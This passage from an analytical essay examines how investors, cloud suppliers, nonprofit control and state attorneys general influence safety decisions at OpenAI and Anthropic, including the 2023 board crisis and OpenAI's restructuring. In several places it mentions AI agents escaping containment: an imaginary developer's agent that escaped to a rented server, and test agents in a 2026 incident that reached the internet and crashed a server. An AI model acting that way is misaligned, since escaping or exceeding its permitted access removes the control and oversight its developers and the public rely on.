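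Impatient shareholders can also slow a developer down. If they make listed companies invest less, as Asker and colleagues found, a listed developer would build fewer data centres and do smaller training runs as well as less safety research. Meta's investors, however, objected to its AI spending only while they doubted it would be profitable. Its shares fell 11% in October 2025, partly because it planned to spend much more on AI. Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes, went ahead anyway. Three months later Meta forecast spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, far above the year before, and the shares rose about 10% because its advertising business was growing strongly.

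Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as a warning to investors that the company does not fully maximise profits, though he thought it played down how much profit the company would give up for safety. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, because it wanted the same rules to bind the whole industry. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. Investors who had read the prospectus had less reason to be shocked by the delay, and would struggle to argue that Anthropic had misled them about its priorities.

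A harder test may come early in 2027. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Around then, it will also be preparing its first annual results as a listed company, and agreements that stop insiders from selling shares will start to expire. Moadel (2026) warned in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* that these expirations could decide whether the share price holds. If Anthropic has to choose between a longer delay and meeting a forecast it has given investors, outsiders will learn more about how a share price affects a developer's caution than they did from one good day in November.

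## Rights that venture and strategic investors hold by contract

Investors can put pressure on OpenAI even though it has no public share price. Investors in a private company negotiate their rights, and the largest can ask for the most, whereas everyone who buys a listed share gets the same rights. An investor's influence can also go beyond these rights. Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI, but when the board fired the chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft helped bring him back within five days.

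### What private investors usually get

Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. The table shows how the most common of these rights would apply to the imaginary private developer, whose managers must decide whether to delay a model after an agent escaped.

| Right | What the investor gets | Use after the escape |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A director with a vote | The director can vote for a delay if management tells the board |
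| Observer seat | Someone who attends board meetings without a vote | The observer can argue for a delay, but the board can usually ask observers to leave |
| Vetoes | Power to block listed decisions, such as selling the company or changing its charter | None, because the list doesn't normally include releasing a model |
| Information rights | Regular accounts and a budget | Little, because accounts don't cover safety incidents |
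| Liquidation preference | Money back before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company or it closes | None |

Perhaps two or three of the forty funds invested in the developer would have a board seat. A director whom a fund appoints still owes duties to the whole company and must keep its secrets. The director could push hard in board meetings for a delay but couldn't warn the public about the agent.

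A liquidation preference affects which dangers an investor worries about. Suppose a fund pays $10 billion for 5% of a developer worth $200 billion, and a scandal later forces a sale of the company for $50 billion. An ordinary shareholder with 5% would receive $2.5 billion. With a standard preference, the fund gets its $10 billion back, provided other investors' claims don't use up the money first. The fund therefore has less reason to fear such a scandal than employees with ordinary shares do, but it still has good reason to fear an accident that leaves the company worthless.

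Preferred shares usually convert into ordinary shares when a company lists, and most of these rights then end. An early investor can therefore lose its board seat in a listing, even as thousands of new shareholders gain votes that a founder can override.

### The power of suppliers and distributors

The imaginary developer's cloud company could delay the next model without using any shareholder right. It runs the data centres, so it could deliver new chips late or refuse to expand. A company that sells the developer's models to its own customers could stop selling them, and neither company would need to own shares to do this.

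SpaceX has power over Anthropic because it can end their computing contract with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, so it might have commercial reasons to do so.

### What the FTC found in three partnerships

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report describes the contracts between the largest cloud companies and the two leading specialist developers (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic). Staff used the FTC's legal powers to obtain internal documents about these partnerships. They withheld many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company had which right.

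At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions by the AI developer it partnered with. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. That clause protected the cloud company's sales and also gave it a say in when a model came out.

The cloud companies also received information that would not appear in any securities filing. One could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. In at least one partnership, the two companies could place engineers on each other's teams, and one company called these engineers the "primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what equipment AI would need.

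The developers had promised to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, an arrangement FTC staff called "circular spending". This reduced the investors' risk. One cloud company calculated that it would recover its building costs even if its partner failed, because it could use the equipment itself or rent it to someone else. An investor with that protection has less to lose if the developer collapses after an accident.

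### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 15 months investigating whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes "material influence" over a company's commercial policy, such as the power to veto plans, from "de facto control", the ability to decide that policy. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, and a high degree of it by 2025, but not control.

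Little of Microsoft's influence during OpenAI's November 2023 crisis came from ordinary shareholder rights. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, but its vetoes mostly covered the usual investor protections, and it couldn't appoint a director. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to put someone on the nonprofit's board. It never did, and the agreements it signed in January 2023 no longer included that right.

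Microsoft also had power over OpenAI as its cloud provider and as a licensee of its technology. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025 and had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In early 2023, OpenAI talked to Microsoft about a plan to work with one of Microsoft's software rivals, and the plan did not go ahead. But Microsoft accepted OpenAI's deal with Apple, and OpenAI found other investors and suppliers.

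During the CMA's investigation, OpenAI first said that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but by September 2024 it was giving the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its power. The CMA redacted the details, so the public does not know what most of these complaints were.

The CMA was investigating commercial policy, and these findings don't show that Microsoft influenced decisions about safety. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources among research, safety work and products.

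Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised after its nonprofit settled with state officials. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, under which OpenAI could buy new computing capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft chose not to supply it. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Microsoft and OpenAI also changed who would decide whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the earlier contract, the nonprofit's board could declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's licence would not cover. Under the new one, an independent panel had to verify the declaration, and Microsoft kept rights to later models until 2032. By negotiating these terms, Microsoft reduced the board's power over what a commercial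 partner could do with OpenAI's most advanced technology.

By late 2026, OpenAI depended much less on Microsoft for computing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730 billion of OpenAI computing contracts, about a third from its deal with Microsoft and about two fifths from one with Oracle. Amazon had become a major investor in OpenAI in March 2026. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how easily its suppliers could withdraw.

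### What Amazon and Google got instead of votes

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic without getting general voting rights. Britain's competition authority examined both partnerships in 2024, when Anthropic was private.

According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic and notes that could convert into more of them, but had no right to a board seat. A side letter (a separate agreement) let Google consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on "significant business issues". The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google. Other investors had similar rights and possibly different aims, and Anthropic bought computing power from more than one supplier. The CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

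The first version of that side letter dated from October 2022, but the CMA learned of it only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon. For 18 months, a competition regulator did not know that a large rival had the right to advise a frontier developer, and an ordinary outsider would have had almost no chance of finding out.

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Amazon's rights to consult with and advise Anthropic, like Google's, and to raise concerns about significant business issues. The CMA did not decide whether these rights and the supply contracts gave Amazon material influence, because Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold for an investigation and the two companies' combined market share was also too small.

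Amazon's and Google's investments had grown greatly by the time Anthropic listed. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued Amazon's shares at about $161 billion and Google's at $147 billion. These shares still carried no votes. Amazon also held notes that would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6% if they all converted. A 12% limit on conversion prevented this, and Amazon chose not to waive it for the listing.

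Google's and Amazon's commercial ties to Anthropic probably matter more than their lack of votes. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Google had invested about $33 billion and Amazon about $18 billion, so each is due to receive several times what it invested. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft.

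Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon would come to about $7 billion a quarter if spread evenly. They fall due only as the two companies deliver the capacity, but delaying a model by three months would not reduce them. As suppliers, Google and Amazon therefore have little reason to object to a delay.

The cloud companies have more reason to object as distributors. Lichtenberg reported that from January to September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue by selling Claude, its AI model, through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee on those sales. Anthropic warned investors that these partners might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's, or use what they learned about its business to compete with it. It called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

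Google also has a financial lever tied to growth. In April 2026, it promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, with $10 billion immediately and the rest when Anthropic met certain milestones (Nolan, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported from the contracts that Google can tie the remaining $30 billion to revenue targets. If a safety delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, the company could lose money it had planned to spend on computing. The money Anthropic raised by listing should make that threat less serious.

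The public can read about these terms only because Anthropic went public and had to file its important contracts. Anthropic still blacked out Google's revenue targets and the capacity amounts that trigger Amazon's payments, so outsiders know that Google can reward Anthropic for growing quickly, but not how quickly it must grow.

Anthropic has more protection from any one supplier than OpenAI had in 2023. A 2026 funding statement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, lists new computing agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX. In November 2023, OpenAI could get computing on that scale only from Microsoft. Anthropic can also end its minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to AIStockWire.

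### The five days at OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI was a capped-profit company under a nonprofit. The nonprofit's board chose its own members and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Microsoft and the venture investors couldn't appoint directors, remove them or veto their choice of chief executive. OpenAI had told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned them that its mission came before profit.

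The board had shrunk from nine members to six earlier that year, which made four votes a majority. One of the three who left was Reid Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board.

On Friday 17 November, four OpenAI directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he resigned that evening. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Microsoft had less than an hour's warning, according to the CMA.

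Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, and he and other executives negotiated with the directors. Reuters reported that some investors explored legal action. They would probably have struggled to win, because the directors' main duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and the investors had accepted that when they invested.

On Sunday, the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Just before midnight, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI research laboratory.

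On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday morning, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised a job at matching pay to any OpenAI employee who wanted one.

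OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley resigned, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he agreed to an investigation into what had happened.

### Why the board gave way

The board still had the legal power to keep Altman out on Tuesday night, but doing so would probably have left it in charge of a company with almost no staff.

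Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees at matching pay made their threat to resign believable, because they would lose much less by leaving. Signing together also meant their departure would matter, whereas an engineer who resigns alone changes nothing.

The computing contract made Microsoft's offer believable. Researchers who moved to Microsoft would have had the machines they were already using, along with Microsoft's licence to most of OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Semafor reported that OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised in January, much of which would come as cloud services. Microsoft therefore still had money and computing capacity that OpenAI needed.

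Employees also had a large financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who expected to sell $3 million of shares could have lost most of that money if the company fell apart. The sale went ahead after Altman returned. It doesn't explain everyone's signature, because many employees also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly.

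The CMA reviewed internal documents and concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of events. Without Microsoft's support, Altman might not have returned, but his executives and staff also played important parts. After the existing directors agreed in principle to Altman's return, Microsoft influenced the choice of new board members only indirectly, through Altman, and its role was not decisive.

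Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the nonprofit's board that December and gave it up the following July. The seat probably added little to its influence, since Microsoft had already applied a lot of pressure without one.

### Whether investors rescued OpenAI or defeated a safety check

Many people at OpenAI thought investors and staff had saved the company from an incompetent board. The directors had dismissed a popular chief executive without preparing his staff, consulting their main supplier or explaining why. In 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

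The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI published only this summary, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

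Toner and McCauley defended Altman's dismissal in The Economist in May 2024, arguing that self-governance can't reliably withstand profit incentives. Toner said in an interview that month that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman's supporters dispute this description of him.

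WilmerHale's finding doesn't prove that the board was wrong to remove the chief executive. The directors may not have been reacting to a dangerous model, but they couldn't oversee safety if they couldn't trust what he told them. Removing him for that reason would have been part of their job, even if they did it badly.

Both accounts can be partly right. The directors made it easy for others to oppose them, and their opponents had a lot of money at stake. It is hard to know what would have happened if the board had published detailed evidence on the Friday. Some staff might have refused to sign the letter, and Microsoft might have hesitated to hire Altman, but the share sale and loyalty to Altman might still have been enough to defeat the board.

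The threat to move to Microsoft would have been a problem for even a perfectly prepared board. When executives warned that OpenAI might collapse, Toner reportedly replied that a collapse could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. That argument is plausible if a collapse stops dangerous work, but much weaker if the same researchers continue the work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no authority over them.

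### Who could take part

OpenAI's private ownership limited who could put pressure on its board, though it didn't protect the board from outside pressure altogether. Microsoft and Thrive could act within hours because they knew the executives and controlled things OpenAI needed. Someone who thought the board was right had no shares to buy or vote, and a pension fund with money in one of OpenAI's venture investors would have been just as powerless.

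Microsoft's shares gave the public its only clear price signal. They fell by nearly 2% on the Friday, then rose about 2% to a record close on Monday, after Microsoft hired Altman. Microsoft's investors were judging whether the company would keep access to OpenAI's people and technology, and they would have had good reason to welcome the hiring even if it was bad for safety.

The crisis at OpenAI is a problem for the fourth premise of the argument against private developers, that nothing similarly powerful replaces the levers a public listing provides. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff had more effect in five days than any shareholder proposal on AI has had. But they used their power to overrule the board, which was supposed to put safety ahead of profit. Strong outside pressure on a private developer can therefore leave the public unprotected.

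The board might not have survived even if OpenAI had been publicly listed. With the same nonprofit in control, public shareholders couldn't have removed the directors, but the share price would probably have dropped sharply when trading opened on Monday. Employees could have sold their shares without waiting for Thrive to buy them, though for less money. Securities law would have required OpenAI to report Altman's departure within four business days, but not to give the board's reasons for dismissing him.

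### Investors who asked for more safety

The CMA's published decisions on Microsoft, Amazon and Google contain no example of an investor using a contract right to demand more caution from a developer. This is weak evidence that investors never do so, because the CMA was studying competition and removed many details from the published versions. A private investor could also win a safety concession without either side announcing it.

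The closest public example involved a donor, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). In 2017, it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it mainly wanted to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It could bargain for that because OpenAI was then a nonprofit that needed donations. Two years later, OpenAI began raising far larger sums from investors who wanted a return.

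DeepMind's founders also sought safety terms by contract, reportedly making an ethics board a condition of the company's sale to Google in 2014. But as sellers they were giving up control, and they had the most bargaining power before they signed. Google later rejected DeepMind's attempts to gain more independence.

Microsoft, a strategic investor in OpenAI, had agreed with the company that a joint Deployment Safety Board would review powerful models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed it.

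Some investors have hoped to improve a developer's behaviour simply by being involved. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about extinction from AI, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. He has said he is torn about this approach because funding a safety-minded developer also helps spread the technology.

Financial contracts could include stronger safety terms. Google can release money to Anthropic when Anthropic meets revenue targets, and an investor could likewise release money when an outside evaluator confirms that a developer has fixed a containment failure. Lenders could tie interest rates to safety. According to Rijo, Anthropic's notes to the chipmaker Broadcom, which can replace up to $42 billion of chip rent, carry 9% interest if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during a "Breach Period". Many companies already have loans whose interest rate changes with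 their environmental performance. On $10 billion of debt, a four-percentage-point penalty for failing a safety audit would cost a developer $400 million a year.

A fund putting $2 billion into the imaginary private developer could also ask for prompt notice of any escaped agent. If the developer agreed, the fund would learn more than a shareholder in the listed developer, who might never hear about the agent. But the developer would have to want the fund's money enough to agree, and it could refuse if other investors were offering the same amount without conditions.

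## Profit caps and control by a nonprofit

Investors usually bargain for more rights than the public gets, but OpenAI persuaded its early investors to accept fewer. From 2019 to October 2025, they held stakes in a company that capped their profits and was controlled by a nonprofit. This structure also gave state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states, a power over OpenAI that they don't have over an ordinary company. In 2025, they used it to help keep the nonprofit in control.

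### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. OpenAI (2025) told a court that it received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. By 2017, its founders thought that building AGI would cost far more than donors would give. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there.

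OpenAI (2019) explained the terms in a blog post:

- The company capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment in the first round, and at a negotiated limit after that. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.
- Investors and employees signed an agreement that put the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, ahead of their financial stakes.
- Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake. Those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts.

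OpenAI's investors gave up the power to choose directors and any right to insist on a profit. The company could reinvest everything it earned, or merge with a more careful rival and pay investors nothing. *Investments are donations*, from the German technology site heise online, pointed out that OpenAI's website still warned investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" while the company was planning to become more profit-oriented.

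### Why a distant cap barely changes incentives

When OpenAI announced its profit cap, TechCrunch calculated that a first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Below that cap, the investor keeps every extra dollar, as an ordinary shareholder would.

Suppose the $10 million stake has grown to $300 million, and a three-month delay would lower the company's value by 0.4%. The investor would lose $1.2 million with or without the cap, so the cap doesn't make the investor more willing to accept the delay.

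The cap discourages some extreme gambles. Suppose a careful plan would certainly turn the $10 million into $30 million, while a reckless one has a 1% chance of turning it into $5 billion and otherwise loses everything. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $50 million on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it. The cap limits the payout to $1 billion, which lowers the reckless plan's average value to $10 million, so the investor prefers the careful plan. But the cap has no effect on a gamble with a 5% chance of returning $800 million, because that payout is below the limit. This gamble is worth $40 million on average, so the investor would still choose it over the careful plan.

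Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI defended the 100-times cap by predicting that AGI would be worth many times more, so most of the value would still go to humanity. That argument is about who gets the money, and it gives investors no reason to be careful while OpenAI develops AGI.

Microsoft accepted lower caps than the first investors did. OpenAI refused to disclose Microsoft's cap in 2019, but the figures appear in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in January 2026 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

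| Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion (2021) | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion (2023) | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

A cap that rises 20% a year doubles in just under four years, so it would have restrained Microsoft only once OpenAI's profits had overtaken it.

### What attorneys general can do

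A charity has no owners who can sue it for breaking its promises, as a company's shareholders can, so the law gives a public official the job of holding it to its purpose.

OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general has authority because the nonprofit is incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

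These officials can demand documents, object to a transaction and take a charity to court. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, pointed out in a letter to California's attorney general that state law lets the office sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. OpenAI might dispute that this power applies to a Delaware corporation, because it has argued in court that a related section of the same code covers only California corporations.

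Voters elect both attorneys general. Delaware's represents all of humanity, but a state of only about a million people elects that official. Someone in Nigeria or Japan is equally a beneficiary but has no vote and, in practice, no way to make either attorney general act.

Members of the public generally can't sue a charity over how it spends its money, because that would let anyone harass it with lawsuits. Donors usually can't sue either, because they no longer own what they gave. In Fortune (2025), law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari compared donors to parents who have no say in whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. A donor can sue if they attached a binding condition to the gift, or if the attorney general gives them permission to sue in the state's name. California refused to give Musk that permission.

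### The plan to remove the nonprofit from control

Altman had been considering a change for years. In February 2022, he sent Microsoft a restructuring plan that would have taken formal control away from the nonprofit. One reason was that a charity risks its tax status if it enriches private investors.

A similar plan became public in September 2024, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. In December, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into an independent public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have owned shares and funded work in areas such as health and education, but it would no longer have overseen the company.

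Investors had given OpenAI strong reasons to restructure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it didn't do so within two years. SoftBank later agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't finished by the end of 2025.

Opponents of the plan had no comparable financial power. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. That month, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former staff, AI researchers and legal scholars, asked the two attorneys general to block the plan. California charities also petitioned for a stronger defence of the nonprofit's assets.

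OpenAI reversed course on 5 May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In March, the judge in Musk's case had refused to halt the restructuring, but warned that if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip" his way.

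The attorneys general had so much influence because OpenAI needed them to agree not to challenge its new structure. Without that agreement, investors would have been buying into a company whose structure a state might later ask a court to undo, and SoftBank's deadline made a long legal fight expensive. An attorney general who objected to an ordinary decision, such as releasing a model, would have had much less leverage.

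The coalition also objected to the new plan. The old company had put its mission first, and the coalition asked for the new corporation's charter to do the same. The final terms put the mission first for safety and security decisions but kept a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty for everything else. The coalition couldn't force this change, and the published documents don't show whether its argument prompted it. But the change was more specific than anything shareholders have won through an AI proposal at a listed company.

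### The end of the caps

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. Investors exchanged their capped stakes for ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. According to OpenAI, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

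The foundation also got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is above a set level after 15 years. The higher the price, the more shares it receives. The foundation committed $25 billion to health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Under the old terms, investors were first in line until they reached their caps. An OpenAI representative testified that the caps for OpenAI LP added up to more than $250 billion. If D is the total that OpenAI ever pays its owners and C is the sum of the caps, the nonprofit would have received:

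Old terms: D − C, or nothing if D is below C

New terms: 26% × D

The two are equal when D = C ÷ 0.74, which is about $338 billion if the caps come to $250 billion.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
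| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

This leaves out the warrant, which would help the nonprofit most in the bottom rows, and any new shares that dilute its stake. It also understates the caps, because later investors added to them. If the caps totaled $500 billion, the break-even point would be about $676 billion. Even so, the nonprofit clearly gave up a large part of the gains in the most extreme outcomes in exchange for money it can use much sooner.

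The cap existed because of extreme outcomes. If one company built AGI and earned trillions, the old terms would have sent most of the money to a charity. The new terms send most of it to investors and employees, which also restores their incentive to back a reckless plan with a tiny chance of an enormous return.

### The conditions California and Delaware obtained

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which Bonta agreed not to object. Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments. The most important for safety are:

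- **Control of the board.** The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them.
- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- **Power to stop a release.** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
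- **A separate chair.** The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. He can attend the corporation's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- **More separation between the boards.** Within a year, at least one more nonprofit director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- **Reports and meetings.** The corporation must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.

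The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a cut in its own Class N rights. California can hire experts to review the proposed change at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement doesn't explicitly let the attorney general veto the change, but 21 days is long enough to go to court.

If the imaginary private developer had the same structure when its agent escaped to a rented server, its directors couldn't lawfully reject a three-month delay just because it would cost $4 billion in sales. The nonprofit's committee could also impose the delay over the directors' objections, which no shareholder of the listed developer could do.

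But someone has to tell the committee about the agent. The chair is entitled to whatever safety information the corporation's directors receive, but managers might not tell the directors. The California agreement doesn't require the company to report individual incidents to Attorney General Bonta either, so he might not learn about the agent until the next quarterly meeting, if he learns about it at all. If the committee knew and did nothing, only an attorney general could go to court to enforce the agreement, because nobody else is a party to it.

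### Whether anyone has used the conditions

The committee has delayed models at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to a transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a nonprofit's control has changed safety decisions at a frontier developer, but it doesn't show that the states' conditions made the difference. The committee already had this authority in September 2024, more than a year before the agreements, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models it delayed, when or for how long. If a company readily agrees to every request, it may take safety seriously, or the requests may have been easy to meet.

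The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was a harder challenge for the committee. OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the June alert, and on 7 July they resumed cyber evaluations after patching a server that the agents had crashed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee its investigation.

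The attack also showed that it is unclear what the committee can stop. Its clearest power under the agreements is to halt a release, but these models were still in testing. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", which ought to include a test that lets agents onto the internet. Its approval right depends on a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation, which OpenAI hasn't published.

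Not For Private Gain reviewed each condition in September. It rated OpenAI compliant on nonprofit control and the power to halt releases, but "potentially noncompliant" on putting the mission first in safety decisions and on giving the nonprofit enough resources. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no sign that they had their own staff. OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it had to do by late October. The two directors it had appointed in July joined both boards and run companies that are large OpenAI customers.

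At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the corporation "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely. But the agreements make the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety as well as giving away money.

### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission himself

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and left its board in 2018. In August 2024, he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had taken his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business that would make them rich. He later added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of helping them. xAI joined him as a plaintiff.

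Musk first had to show that a donor could bring the case at all. OpenAI made three arguments against him:

1. A donor can enforce a charitable gift in California only by keeping some interest in the property, such as a right to get it back. Musk had kept none.
2. Musk hadn't legally been the donor. He had given the money to another nonprofit and to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose managers own the money once it is paid in. They then gave it to OpenAI.
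3. A gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create a trust that anyone can enforce.

Musk replied that he had given the money for a specific purpose and on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly.

In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had standing. She relied on a 1964 case in which California's Supreme Court let people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust sue, partly because an attorney general can't police every charity. She also relied on a more recent legal treatise, under which donors could enforce trusts they created. Musk had standing even though the money had passed through intermediaries, because they had followed his advice about where to send it. She left for trial whether he had attached the two conditions to the money.

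Both sides had useful evidence. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop donating unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman answered that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Two months later, Brockman wrote in his private notes that converting the company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". But Musk had himself proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, to fund OpenAI's research. He also didn't reply when Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that his donations came without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

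On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide who was right. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A claim for breach of a charitable trust has a three-year limit, and the claims against Microsoft also failed because they were filed too late, as Daily Journal explained.

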